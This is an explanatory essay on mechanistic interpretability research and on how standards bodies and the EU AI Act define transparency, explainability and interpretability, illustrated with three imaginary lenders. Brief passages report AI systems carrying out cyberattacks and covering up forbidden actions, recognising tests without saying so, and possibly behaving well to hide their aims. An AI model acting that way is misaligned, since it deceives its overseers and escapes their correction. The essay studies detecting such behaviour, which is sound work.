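Finding circuits by hand is slow. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers published a method that produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that were active on a single prompt and how they influenced one another and the output. To make one, they replaced parts of the language model with a more readable substitute built from features. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that the graphs gave the researchers, who were specialists studying their own company's model, satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful analyses captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

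Sparse autoencoders are incomplete in a different way, because they reconstruct a layer's activations imperfectly. Researchers can measure the effect by replacing the activations with the reconstruction and seeing how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. That estimate was for a single layer, and studying a circuit may require autoencoders in several.

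Many papers reported a more flattering number, the share of the loss recovered, where "loss" measures how badly the model predicts text:

share recovered = (loss with the layer set to zero − loss with the autoencoder) / (loss with the layer set to zero − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 2.0, the autoencoder raises it to 2.2, and setting the layer to zero raises it to 10. The share recovered is 7.8/8.0, or 97.5%. This looks nearly perfect because the autoencoder is being compared with removing an entire layer. But when a model is already good, improving its loss slightly takes much more training, so an increase of 0.2 can cancel the gains from much of that training. Leo Gao, another researcher, replied to Bushnaq that the measure gives misleadingly large numbers. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, agreed with the general point but thought it was hard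 to convert losses into computing power reliably. He guessed that autoencoders could be useful despite their errors.

His team then tested that guess. In 2025, it reported negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, including detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. A simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations did better, especially on prompts unlike those in its training data. The features may still be meaningful, and a person may learn something from a feature's label that a classifier doesn't provide. But the results removed one of the easier arguments for autoencoders, which was that if they had found the model's real concepts, they should be good at detecting one.

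### Were the neurons readable all along?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. He had helped produce some of that evidence, and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. He trained a new version of InceptionV1 with architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn, keeping the model's size and training data the same. In the last layer, almost none of the original model's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% of the new model's.

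Cammarata thinks most apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons that extend into neighbouring concepts as they learn. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last would think the neuron had two unrelated jobs. A neuron has two "poles" because its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, but warns that the figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations a researcher includes.

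In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) took measurements on another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they set the weakest 92.2% of each token's activations to zero in the parts of the network they tested, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them. Given only a neuron's description, a second model could tell a passage that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

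Writing such a passage is a harder test than telling one apart from random text. A vague description would probably not be enough to write one, while random text usually has nothing to do with the neuron's subject. Tigges and colleagues also used the descriptions to simulate strong activations token by token, and the simulations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

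Their figures on weak activations came from one model. A pseudonymous researcher, inneratom-ai (2026), repeated the measurement on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9% of its neurons for each token and the largest needed 21.5%. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many. Larger models are therefore cleaner by percentage, but tracing how one produced a single word involves far more neurons.

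Other researchers objected to the larger conclusion. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, says that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. It also says that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the leading models.

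Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. Cammarata is counting neurons whose function somebody can name, while Hilton is talking about the workings of the whole network. In Lipton's terms, a network could be largely decomposable, because its parts have intuitive explanations, and still be far from simulatable. The bank might label all 200 neurons in the two main layers of its network and still not know how they combine to refuse one applicant and accept her neighbour.

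If Cammarata is right, though, large networks may be closer to being intrinsically interpretable, in the TS 6254 sense, than the committee's example of millions of parameters suggests.

### A complete account or useful tools

Barez and colleagues distinguish six orientations within mechanistic interpretability, including two they call ambitious and pragmatic. Ambitious researchers want a complete account of how a network operates, while pragmatic researchers want tools that help with a specific problem and will accept a partial understanding of the model if the tools work.

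The best argument for ambition is that researchers may need it to show that a model lacks a capability. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, ask whether anyone can credibly claim that a model has no deceptive capabilities without understanding how it makes decisions. A tool that detects deception in 99 of 100 known cases can't support that claim, because the hundredth case may be the one that matters and there may be kinds of deception that nobody thought to test. Finding a circuit for one behaviour doesn't help much either, since the danger could be elsewhere in the network. Behavioural tests can also miss kinds of deception that nobody thought to test, and Barez and colleagues add that they may fail against a model that behaves well only to hide its real aims.

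The pragmatic reply is partly about time. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" over the previous year. The team would instead choose problems that bear directly on making AI go well and measure its progress on them. In a talk the following day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda began with Anthropic research that had influenced him, on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise that it was being tested. The researchers could investigate that question without a complete account of Claude.

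The case for practical tests is also scientific. Orgad and colleagues think applying a finding tests it more strictly, since an insight that reflects only the quirks of one analysis probably won't improve anything. They cite a benchmark on which ordinary prompting and further training often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did. Of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on this subject, 21.8% had at least one reviewer who objected to their lack of practical use. Orgad and colleagues still want exploratory research to continue, because some useful methods grew out of work with no immediate application.

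Anthropic's interpretability team had been the best-known group pursuing the ambitious approach. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team's main focus had historically been a long-term agenda "aimed at fully understanding the mechanisms" of neural networks. Over the previous year, it had shifted substantially towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic science.

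Lindsey mainly cites practical needs. Newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who read only their text may miss problems. Claude and other systems had also carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. These reasons don't show that complete understanding is impossible, but the team that did most to promote that goal no longer puts it first.

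The partial tools have become fairly good. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model. One turns a list of activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Anthropic's auditors used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model represented a situation as a test but didn't mention it. The training rewards accurate rebuilding and doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so a description can be fluent and convincing without being faithful. The team therefore checked its case studies with independent methods.

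Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, another way to read out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions. They ask readers to treat the result like a colleague's preliminary findings at a lab meeting.

Single neurons can be useful too. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked neurons from open models by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They could also steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. Shone and Dunlap also examined models trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge and found that most of the unlearning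 methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, which a test of the models' answers could easily have missed.

None of these tools would satisfy Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition by itself. A written description of an activation isn't a causal chain, and a neuron that detects harmful text may be only one of many that affect what the model does next. These limits hardly matter to an auditor who wants to know whether a model treated a particular exercise as a test, but they matter a great deal to a regulator who wants an assurance that a model contains nothing dangerous. No tool available in 2026 comes close to providing that assurance.

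### Who does the understanding

The people who read mechanistic explanations are nearly always specialists themselves. Orgad and colleagues write that users of these methods need a deep understanding of model internals and familiarity with specialised software, and that most methods also require access to the model's weights and activations. They contrast these users with a radiologist, who needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features. A finding that "layers 7 and 9 interact together" is little help even to a developer looking for a bug.

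The explanations also usually cover only one behaviour. Many studies of language models examine only how the model predicts a single next token, although people use these models to write whole documents. When a developer says it can interpret its model, the evidence may be a circuit for one task, labels for a set of features, or a detector that works on certain prompts. Each can be a real achievement, but none is an interpretation of the whole model.

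Suppose a bank's neural network refuses an applicant a loan. A successful study might identify a dozen neurons that respond to certain postcodes, and show that the network approves the loan when they are switched off. Engineers could use that finding to repair the network, but someone would still have to write the applicant a letter explaining the decision.

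## Can a system meet one definition and fail another?

A system can meet one definition and fail another because the definitions differ on what someone has to describe, for whom, whether the description has to be true, and how anyone could check.

| Definition | What somebody must describe | For whom | Must it be true? | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO transparency | The system | "Relevant" stakeholders | Only if "appropriate" includes "true" | Agree on a list of information, then see who received it |
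| ISO explainability (ISO/IEC 22989) | Important factors behind the results | Humans in general | The factors must have influenced the results | Change a factor and see whether the result changes |
| ISO explainability (TS 6254) | Reasons for the system's behaviour | A given audience | A justification need not be what the system used | Test whether the audience comprehends the reasons |
| Intrinsic interpretability | The model's criteria and decision process | Not specified | The model is its own description | Ask somebody to read the model |
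| IEEE transparency | Causes of an action, decision or behaviour | A particular stakeholder | Yes | See whether each required feature is present, which doesn't test truth |
| IEEE explainability | Internal state and decision-making | Non-experts | Yes, as a part of IEEE transparency | As for IEEE transparency |
| ETSI transparency | An action, with nothing hidden | Not specified | Hidden properties rule it out | Inspect the records |
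| NIST explainability | Mechanisms behind the system's operation | Not specified | Yes, under NIST's separate accuracy principle | No set test |
| NIST interpretability | What an output means in context | Users | As above | No set test |
| Simulatability (Lipton) | The whole model | A person with a reasonable amount of time | The model is its own description | Have somebody calculate an output by hand |
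| Mechanistic understanding (narrow technical sense) | Causes inside the network | In practice, specialists | Yes | Change the parts and see whether the output changes as predicted |

The definitions differ most on truthfulness. IEEE requires honesty, while the published text of ISO/IEC TS 6254 leaves room for something less. It states that an end user who wants to do something about a decision, such as a loan applicant, is better served by an explanation of things they can understand and control. Such an explanation can "optimize for comprehension (and control) over faithfulness" to the system's inner workings.

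Definitions from software engineering have a similar gap. In *In Terms of Explainability*, Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026) compared four of them and found no explicit requirement that an explanation be correct. They propose that an explanation should be "provably correct" information that measurably contributes to somebody's understanding. One could argue that the four definitions already imply correctness, since they all mention understanding or interpreting and a falsehood can't help anyone understand a system, but it is safer to state the requirement.

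Leue and colleagues call an explanation correct if it can be deduced from provably correct models of the system and its surroundings. They support the proposal with two imagined traffic scenarios, including one in which an ambulance driver needs a safe route through a junction. The scenarios give a good reason to want correct explanations, but they don't show that anyone can prove an explanation correct. Proof may be feasible for software that engineers built from a formal design, but the only exact model of a trained network is usually the network itself.

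### Three imaginary lenders

The following example is constructed to make the definitions come apart, so it is no guide to how often they do so in practice.

Lender A uses a secret scorecard:

score = 600 − 40 × missed payments − 2 × debt-to-income ratio (in %) + 10 × years in the job

An applicant needs 580 points. One applicant has missed one payment, has a ratio of 30% and has been in her job for four years:

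600 − 40 − 60 + 40 = 540

The lender refuses her the loan. Without the missed payment, she would have scored 580 and got it. Loan officers can see the scorecard, but nobody outside the lender can, and her refusal letter gives no reasons.

Lender B uses a neural network with two million parameters. It sends applicants and the regulator full documentation of the network's data, design, error rates and limitations. A separate program analyses each refusal afterwards and lists reasons for it. Nobody has tested whether those reasons are faithful.

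Lender C uses an eight-billion-parameter language model that anyone can download. The model reads an application, writes out its reasons and gives a decision. Researchers have published one of the model's circuits, which it uses to compare two numbers. The lender has published nothing about how well the model judges loan applications.

In the table below, an asterisk marks a verdict that depends on an undefined word. "Unknown" means the wording is clear enough, but someone would have to investigate the system to reach a verdict.

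| Definition | A: secret scorecard | B: documented network | C: open language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO transparency | No* | Yes* | No* |
| ISO explainability (ISO/IEC 22989) | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| ISO explainability (TS 6254) | Yes for staff, no for applicants | Probably* | Probably* |
| Intrinsic interpretability | Yes | No | No |
| IEEE transparency | Yes for staff, no for applicants | Unknown | Unknown |
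| IEEE explainability | High for staff, none for applicants | Low* | Low* |
| Simulatability | Yes | No | No |
| Mechanistic understanding | Complete | None | Partial |

### The secret scorecard

Lender A fails ISO transparency because it tells outsiders nothing. Its best defence is that its loan officers, who have all the information they need, are the only "relevant" stakeholders. It could also argue that applicants would game a published scorecard. That might justify keeping the points secret, but it hardly justifies hiding the fact that the lender considers missed payments.

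Like the bank's simple formula, the scorecard expresses no factors, so it isn't explainable under ISO/IEC 22989. Under TS 6254, it is explainable to loan officers but not to applicants. The IEEE verdicts differ in the same way, because loan officers receive honest information about the causes of a refusal in a form they understand, while applicants receive none. If loan officers count as the system's users, a guide for them would probably meet the minimum level of compliance that Winfield and colleagues describe.

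The other three definitions concern the model itself, so the scorecard can meet them even if it is kept secret. It is intrinsically interpretable because its criteria can be read directly. It is simulatable because anyone who sees it can calculate the score of 540 in under a minute. Researchers wouldn't normally use the word "mechanistic" for a three-term sum, but anyone who knows the formula knows the whole mechanism.

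Because the formula is so simple, it also shows how many true explanations one refusal can have. The applicant would have reached 580 without the missed payment, with a debt ratio of 10%, or with eight years in her job:

600 − 40 − 20 + 40 = 580

600 − 40 − 60 + 80 = 580

If lender A decided to give reasons, it could mention only the applicant's debt, because she can pay that off but can't undo a missed payment. That explanation would be both useful and faithful. ISO/IEC allow for this kind of choice, as there are often several influential paths from an input to an output.

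A letter that said "We refused you because you missed a payment" would be true in her case, but it would describe the lender's policy poorly. Another applicant with one missed payment, a ratio of 10% and four years in the job would get the loan.

### The documented network

Lender B probably meets the ISO definition of transparency. It has given most of the kinds of information that ISO/IEC list as examples to the people most likely to count as relevant. A critic could reply that information is appropriate only if it includes the parameters, or evidence that the stated reasons are faithful. The definition neither requires nor excludes that reading, which is why the result has an asterisk.

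Suppose the applicant's letter from lender B gives high debt and a short time in her job as the reasons. Under ISO/IEC 22989, the system is explainable only if those factors influenced the result, and nobody knows whether they did. Whether the system is transparent under the IEEE definition also depends on whether they did, because that definition requires honesty.

TS 6254 is easier to satisfy. ISO/IEC kept the distinction between rationales and justifications in the published text, and the letter needs to express only one of them. But a justification must be "sufficient" to choose the decision, and ISO/IEC doesn't specify by whose criteria. If the criteria are the network's, someone could check whether it refuses everyone with that much debt and so little time in a job. If they are a sensible lender's, an experienced credit officer could judge whether the justification is sufficient without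 looking at the network.

The network has no intrinsic interpretability, because its two million parameters are almost exactly the committee's example of an unintelligible structure. The network also isn't simulatable in Lipton's sense. A person who did one multiplication per second would need about 69 eight-hour days to process one application, which is too long even though Lipton left "reasonable" time undefined. A letter with clear thresholds for debt and time in the job could still be simulatable in the TS 6254 sense.

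IEEE explainability depends on how "accessible" the network's decision-making is to non-experts. The applicant sees only another program's summary of that process. Even if a faithful summary counted as access, the network would still be much less explainable to the applicant than lender A's system is to its staff. Nobody has looked for mechanisms inside the network, and the program that writes the letters doesn't look for them either.

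### The open language model

Lender C has disclosed far more numbers than lender B, but it probably still fails ISO transparency because an applicant can't tell from eight billion parameters how often the model wrongly refuses people. According to AI Standards Hub, participants in the 2023 workshop on the ISO/IEC drafts discussed definitions of transparency under which disclosure is so "full" that the information may not be meaningful or understandable.

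Whether Lender C meets the definition also depends on which ISO/IEC text it cites. The vocabulary's definition uses "made available", which ISO/IEC replaced with "communicated" in TS 6254, as a source note in the published version shows. ITI and Orange were therefore following the vocabulary's wording. Lender C has made the weights available but hasn't communicated them to its applicants. Under either wording, it would also have to show that the weights are appropriate information about the lending system as a whole.

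The same assessment applies to the model's written reasons as to lender B's letters. The reasons may well justify a refusal, which would be enough for TS 6254, but they meet ISO/IEC 22989 and IEEE transparency only if they describe what influenced the decision. Leue and colleagues would call lender C's system self-explainable because it is both the system that explains and the system being explained, but under their first definition this does not affect whether the explanation is correct.

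Whether the model meets the IEEE definition of explainability also depends on what "accessible" means, even more than before. The model's internal state is accessible to everyone if the word means "available to the public", but to almost nobody if it means "easy to understand". The second meaning fits better with the working group's concern for non-experts.

Publishing the weights doesn't make the model intrinsically interpretable. A person can't simulate it by hand, because computing a single token at one multiplication per second would take roughly 250 years.

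Lender C has some mechanistic understanding under the narrow definition, which requires an explanation of only part of how an input becomes an output. The circuit might have helped to compare the applicant's debt with her income, but it doesn't show what the model did with the comparison, so it can't explain why she was refused. The circuit wouldn't count under the stricter definition, which requires a complete causal path.

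### Which properties imply others

ISO transparency and intrinsic interpretability are independent, meaning that a system can have both, neither, or either one alone. Lender A has only interpretability, and lender B has only transparency. Lender A would have both if it published its scorecard with a proper guide, and lender B would have neither if it withdrew its documents.

Access to a model is also independent of intrinsic interpretability, as lenders A and C show, and it doesn't guarantee ISO transparency. A lender can meet the ISO definition of transparency but not the IEEE one if it sends out excellent documentation that doesn't give the cause of any decision. Meeting the IEEE definition doesn't guarantee ISO transparency either. A truthful letter telling an applicant why she was refused meets the IEEE definition for her, but the letter doesn't give the regulator any error rates.

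A system that is explainable under ISO/IEC 22989 should also be explainable under TS 6254, at least for people who understand the factors the system expresses. This holds only for single results, because TS 6254 also covers patterns across many decisions.

Intrinsic interpretability makes a system explainable in the TS 6254 sense only to people who can see the model. This is why lender A's system is explainable to its staff but not to its applicants.

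Simulatability does not quite imply intrinsic interpretability. Suppose lender A relabelled its three inputs "factor 1", "factor 2" and "factor 3". A clerk could still calculate 540 but would not know what the applicant had done wrong. Conversely, a very long list of plainly worded rules might be intrinsically interpretable but too long for a person to simulate.

A system that meets the IEEE definition of explainability also meets the IEEE definition of transparency, because the working group decided that it should. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) instead makes explainability the top-level term, with transparency and interpretability beneath it. It takes this scheme from Lipton but renames his "interpretability" as "explainability" and uses "interpretability" mainly for post-hoc explanations. In TS 6254, by contrast, ISO/IEC state that explainability does not include transparency.

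Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, agree with IEEE that transparency includes explainability, but they nearly reverse the audiences. They intend transparency for people without a technical background, while explainability only requires that experts in the relevant field can understand. For IEEE, explainability is the part of transparency that non-experts can use.

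### Taxonomies across fields

Whether lender B is transparent depends on the research taxonomy. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) separates the transparency of a system from the interpretability of the model inside it, and allows a system to become transparent through explanations, so lender B could qualify. Under *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, lender B could not qualify, because a model is transparent only if people can understand it by itself. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (2019) requires an explicit and faithful connection to the learning algorithm, so someone would have to test the letters before deciding whether lender B qualifies.

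*Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) defines interpretability relative to a person, as the degree to which that person gains, and can use, the information in a system's explanations and in anything else the system reveals about how it works. Lender A's scorecard is the easiest of the three models to read, but it would be the least interpretable to the applicant because she gets no information from it.

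Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues (2022) tried to unify the terms in *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI*. They invited 18 experts to an online round table in April 2021 and drew up a taxonomy for eight fields, including law, sociology, healthcare and machine learning. They compare developers' and legislators' views of transparency to two ways of looking at a car. Developers think of the pistons and how they drive the engine, whereas legislators think of what the driver needs to know to start, steer and stop the car.

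Their shared definition of interpretability draws on mathematical logic, where a theory can be translated into another so that every theorem remains valid. An AI system is interpretable if somebody can translate its working principles and outcomes into human-understandable language "without affecting the validity of the system". Lender A's scorecard easily meets this definition. Lender B's letters can't preserve everything in two million parameters, but Graziani and colleagues relax the definition to allow approximations that stay as valid as possible. Most post-hoc methods meet the relaxed definition, but it leaves open how much error is acceptable.

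The taxonomy also gives separate definitions of interpretability for some fields. In EU law, it means supplying meaningful information about a system's logic, significance and consequences, while in sociology it has to define a relationship of trust between human and machine. Graziani and colleagues write that they didn't want to impose one taxonomy over another. Their taxonomy is useful as a dictionary, but a lender who promised "interpretability" would still have to say which field's definition it meant.

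They give transparency a single meaning across fields, which is that people know the role of a system's components and its overall behaviour, and can simulate it. Their classification of methods doesn't fit this definition very well, because it counts feature-importance scores as providing transparency, although nobody can simulate a network from a list of scores. Perhaps they meant that such methods make a system more transparent than it was.

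### Do the definitions differ only in emphasis?

Some pairs of definitions merely stress different parts of the same aim, which is to help people understand AI systems. *Transparent AI* (2025), like the review by Paterakis and colleagues, assigns "how" to interpretability and "why" to explainability, while NIST does the reverse. Both sides recognise the same two questions, so a glossary would clear up the disagreement.

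A glossary can't do the same for transparency, because the two definitions differ in more than emphasis and give opposite results for the two lenders. Lender B meets the ISO definition and lender A doesn't. Under the definition from Graziani and colleagues, lender A passes, since its staff know the scorecard and can simulate it, and lender B fails.

The objection is stronger against the example itself. If lender A published its scorecard and sent honest letters, it would satisfy nearly every definition in the table, and many simple models could do the same. Systems meet one definition and fail another mainly when the model is secret or too large to read. Such cases are not unusual. Rudin thinks that COMPAS, the risk tool used in American courts, is much like lender A's scorecard, and many language models have public weights but are too large to read.

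*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto on the field's open problems, reports that some researchers consider trying to define these terms futile or even counterproductive. The manifesto favours definitions that take account of how people already use the words. Most of the people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed also thought shared definitions were important.

Even if the sceptics are right about the words, the two lenders would need to make different changes. Lender A could meet ISO transparency by writing to its applicants and the regulator, without changing its scorecard. Lender B has already written to them, but it would probably have to replace its network to become transparent in Graziani and colleagues' sense.

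## What do laws and regulators ask for?

The EU's AI Act defines dozens of terms, but not transparency, explainability or interpretability. It does define provider and deployer. In Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, a provider is roughly whoever develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service, and a deployer is whoever uses one under their own authority. A bank that buys a scoring system is its deployer, and a bank that builds one for its own use is both. Under the Act, the loan applicant is an affected person, with different rights from the loan officer who reads her score.

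### Article 13 and the loan officer

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires providers to design a high-risk system so that its operation is transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". This requirement is about interpreting the output rather than the model. Suppose the bank's supplier explains that about one in five applicants with a score of 41 fell behind on repayments, that scores are unreliable for people with no local credit history, and that an officer should look at those people's applications by hand. The officer can then interpret a 41 without knowing how the network calculated it. This kind of interpretation is close to what NIST calls interpretability, the meaning of an output in context.

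The rest of Article 13 is closer to the ISO/IEC definition of transparency. Providers must supply instructions for use, which include the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and maintenance. Unlike the ISO/IEC definition, Article 13 explicitly requires this information to be true, because the instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear". A provider that reports 92% accuracy when the real figure is 81% has breached this requirement, however one interprets the word "appropriate" in the ISO/IEC definition.

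The two items in the list of contents that come closest to explainability both begin "where applicable". The first covers the system's technical capability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, and the second covers information that helps deployers interpret the output. If a system has no tool for explaining its output, the provider can argue that there is nothing to describe under the first item. Another item, which lacks this qualifier, requires the provider to describe the human oversight measures, including technical measures that make outputs easier to interpret.

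The recitals, which are the Act's preamble, go a little further. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72*, deployers should be able to understand how the system works. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals can't create duties that aren't in the articles.

### Article 86 and the applicant

Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a rejected applicant has the right to ask the bank, as deployer, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. She can't rely on Article 13, which benefits the bank. Article 86 applies only if the system is on the list of high-risk uses in Annex III, other than critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects on her that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

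The bank can easily explain the system's role. It could write: "A program scored your application at 41 out of 100. We refuse applications below 50 unless an officer finds a reason for an exception, and the officer found none." This explanation is true and useful, and the bank could give it without knowing anything about the network.

The "main elements of the decision taken" are harder to interpret, because the wording allows two readings. If the decision is the officer's, its main element is the score, which the bank has already mentioned. If the elements include whatever made the score low, the bank needs to know the factors behind it, which requires explainability in the ISO/IEC 22989 sense. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, favours the second reading in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), since it wants explanations that let people challenge a decision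 effectively. That reading is probably better, because it is hard to challenge a score of 41 without knowing what lowered it.

Article 86 does not explicitly require an explanation to be correct. Still, the letter that gives low income as the reason for a refusal based on a postcode would probably not meet the article's requirements, because income was not an element of the bank's decision.

### Annex IV, Recital 27 and the authorities

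Providers must also write technical documentation, mainly for the authorities and bodies that check compliance. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the required contents, which include the "general logic" of the system and its algorithms, the key design choices, what the system optimises for, and "the relevance of the different parameters". This is the closest the Act comes to requiring an explanation of how a model computes its output.

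In the annex, "parameters" presumably means inputs or settings, since a literal reading would require a comment on each of the 12,301 numbers in the bank's network. The annex uses "rationale" for the designers' reasons for their choices, whereas in TS 6254 it means what a system based a decision on. A provider could describe the layers, the training data and the average importance of missed payments without discovering that the network refuses everyone from certain postcodes. The documentation must also include the metrics used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts, and tests using them might reveal the postcode rule even if the description of the logic doesn't.

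The word "explainability" appears in the preamble. *Recital 27* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) describes transparency as developing and using AI systems in a way that allows "appropriate traceability and explainability", while telling people when they are dealing with an AI system, deployers what its limits are, and affected persons what rights they have. The recital summarises non-binding guidelines that an expert group wrote for the Commission in 2019. Nannini and colleagues point out that the group's word was "explicability", which ETSI also prefers, and that explicability covered a system's capabilities and purpose as well as its decisions. The recital treats explainability as part of transparency, as IEEE does.

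| Passage | What somebody must describe or explain | To whom | Nearest definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | What outputs mean, how to use them, and the system's performance and limits | Deployers | NIST interpretability and ISO transparency |
| Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of a decision | Affected persons | ISO explainability (ISO/IEC 22989), if the elements include factors behind a score |
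| Annex IV | General logic, design choices, data and tests | Authorities | ISO transparency, with some NIST explainability |
| Recital 27 (not binding) | Traceability, explainability, limits and rights | Deployers, affected persons and anyone dealing with the system | IEEE transparency, which includes explainability |

No passage requires a model with intrinsic interpretability, or one that a person could simulate. Mechanistic understanding isn't required either.

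### Does the Act "mandate explainability"?

Papers that propose a new explanation method often begin by stating that the AI Act mandates explainability for high-risk systems. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) makes the more careful claim that new laws such as the Act require "the disclosure of [black-box models'] inferential process" and so implicitly require explainable AI.

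Suppose lender B, which has a well-documented network, deletes the program that writes reasons for its refusals. The lender still has its documentation of data, design and error rates, and its officers still have a guide to what each score means, so they can interpret an output. The "where applicable" item no longer applies, because the system has no capability to explain its output. The authorities get a description of the general logic. The lender may well have met its duties as a provider without anyone disclosing how the network gets from a form to a score. It has a problem only as a deployer, when an applicant requests an explanation under Article 86 and the lender can't work out the main elements of the decision.

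There is also a reasonable argument that documentation alone isn't enough. Article 13 begins with a duty about how a system is designed, and an authority could decide that an officer can't use a bare score appropriately unless she can tell whether a typing error produced it. Under Article 14, on human oversight, the people in charge of a system should also be able to interpret its output correctly, and the article mentions taking interpretation tools and methods into account. For a complicated system, the cheapest way to comply might be to use an explanation method.

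The statement is true if "explainability" means giving deployers enough information to make sense of an output and giving affected persons the main elements of a decision, but not if it means that a provider must apply a method such as SHAP or make the model's computation understandable. A paper about a new attribution method usually depends on the second meaning, because the first would not create a need for the method.

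Practitioners also switch between meanings of transparency. VDE's *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a guide from the German electrical engineering association, introduces Article 13 with a definition from an ISO/IEC technical report on software testing, in which transparency is the "level of accessibility to the algorithm and data used". By that definition, lender C would have the most transparent of the three systems because its model is downloadable. But Article 13 is about being able to interpret outputs such as a refusal, which lender C's loan officers might still be unable to do.

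### Scoring explanation methods against the Act

Sovrano and colleagues also tried to work out which explanation methods would help a company comply. They reviewed 30 surveys covering more than 100 methods and kept the ten methods cited by at least ten surveys. All ten can explain any model without looking inside it. The candidates did not include models that people can read from the start, except those used to imitate a black box.

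They rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties in three categories: faithfulness, robustness (whether similar cases get similar explanations, and whether somebody can manipulate them) and complexity. A legal expert on the team then coded which properties each part of the Act calls for. A mandatory property has a weight of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. A method gets no score for a part of the Act that needs a different kind of explanation. For example, Annex IV is about the system in general, so a method that explains only single decisions gets no score for it.

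For Article 86, the calculation for SHAP looks like this, with each rating divided by 5:

faithfulness = average of 5 and 5, divided by 5 = 1.0

robustness = (1 × 4 + 0.5 × 4) / 1.5, divided by 5 = 0.8

complexity = 3 / 5 = 0.6

score = (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.80

| Part of the Act | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 86 | SHAP, 0.80 | Anchors, 0.68 | RuleSHAP, 0.67 |
| Articles 13 and 14 | SHAP, 0.84 | RuleSHAP, 0.70 | PDP, 0.65 |
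| Article 11 and Annex IV | SHAP, 0.76 | RuleSHAP, 0.73 | PDP, 0.70 |

Anchors finds a short if-then rule that almost always gives the model's answer. RuleSHAP uses SHAP values to build a set of rules, and PDP plots how the average output changes with an input.

The scores are less precise than their decimals suggest, because they are based on expert judgements on a five-point scale. ChatGPT drafted these ratings, and Sovrano and colleagues changed every one after reviewing the literature. The rankings held when the team changed the legal weights by up to 0.2, but the team didn't report the same check for the ratings, although the rankings are more sensitive to them. If SHAP's rating for level of detail were 2 instead of 3, its score for Annex IV would fall from 0.76 to 0.69, and it would drop from first place to third.

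The high ratings for faithfulness are also debatable. SHAP got the maximum rating for including every input that matters and no others, but two loan models that combine the same inputs differently can have identical SHAP values. Anchors, which ranked second for Article 86, could easily have produced the misleading explanation about low income in the letter, because it searches for a rule that is nearly always right and covers as many cases as possible. An income under €18,000 always leads to a refusal, and that rule covers 200 of the 1,000 applicants, while the postcode rule covers only 120.

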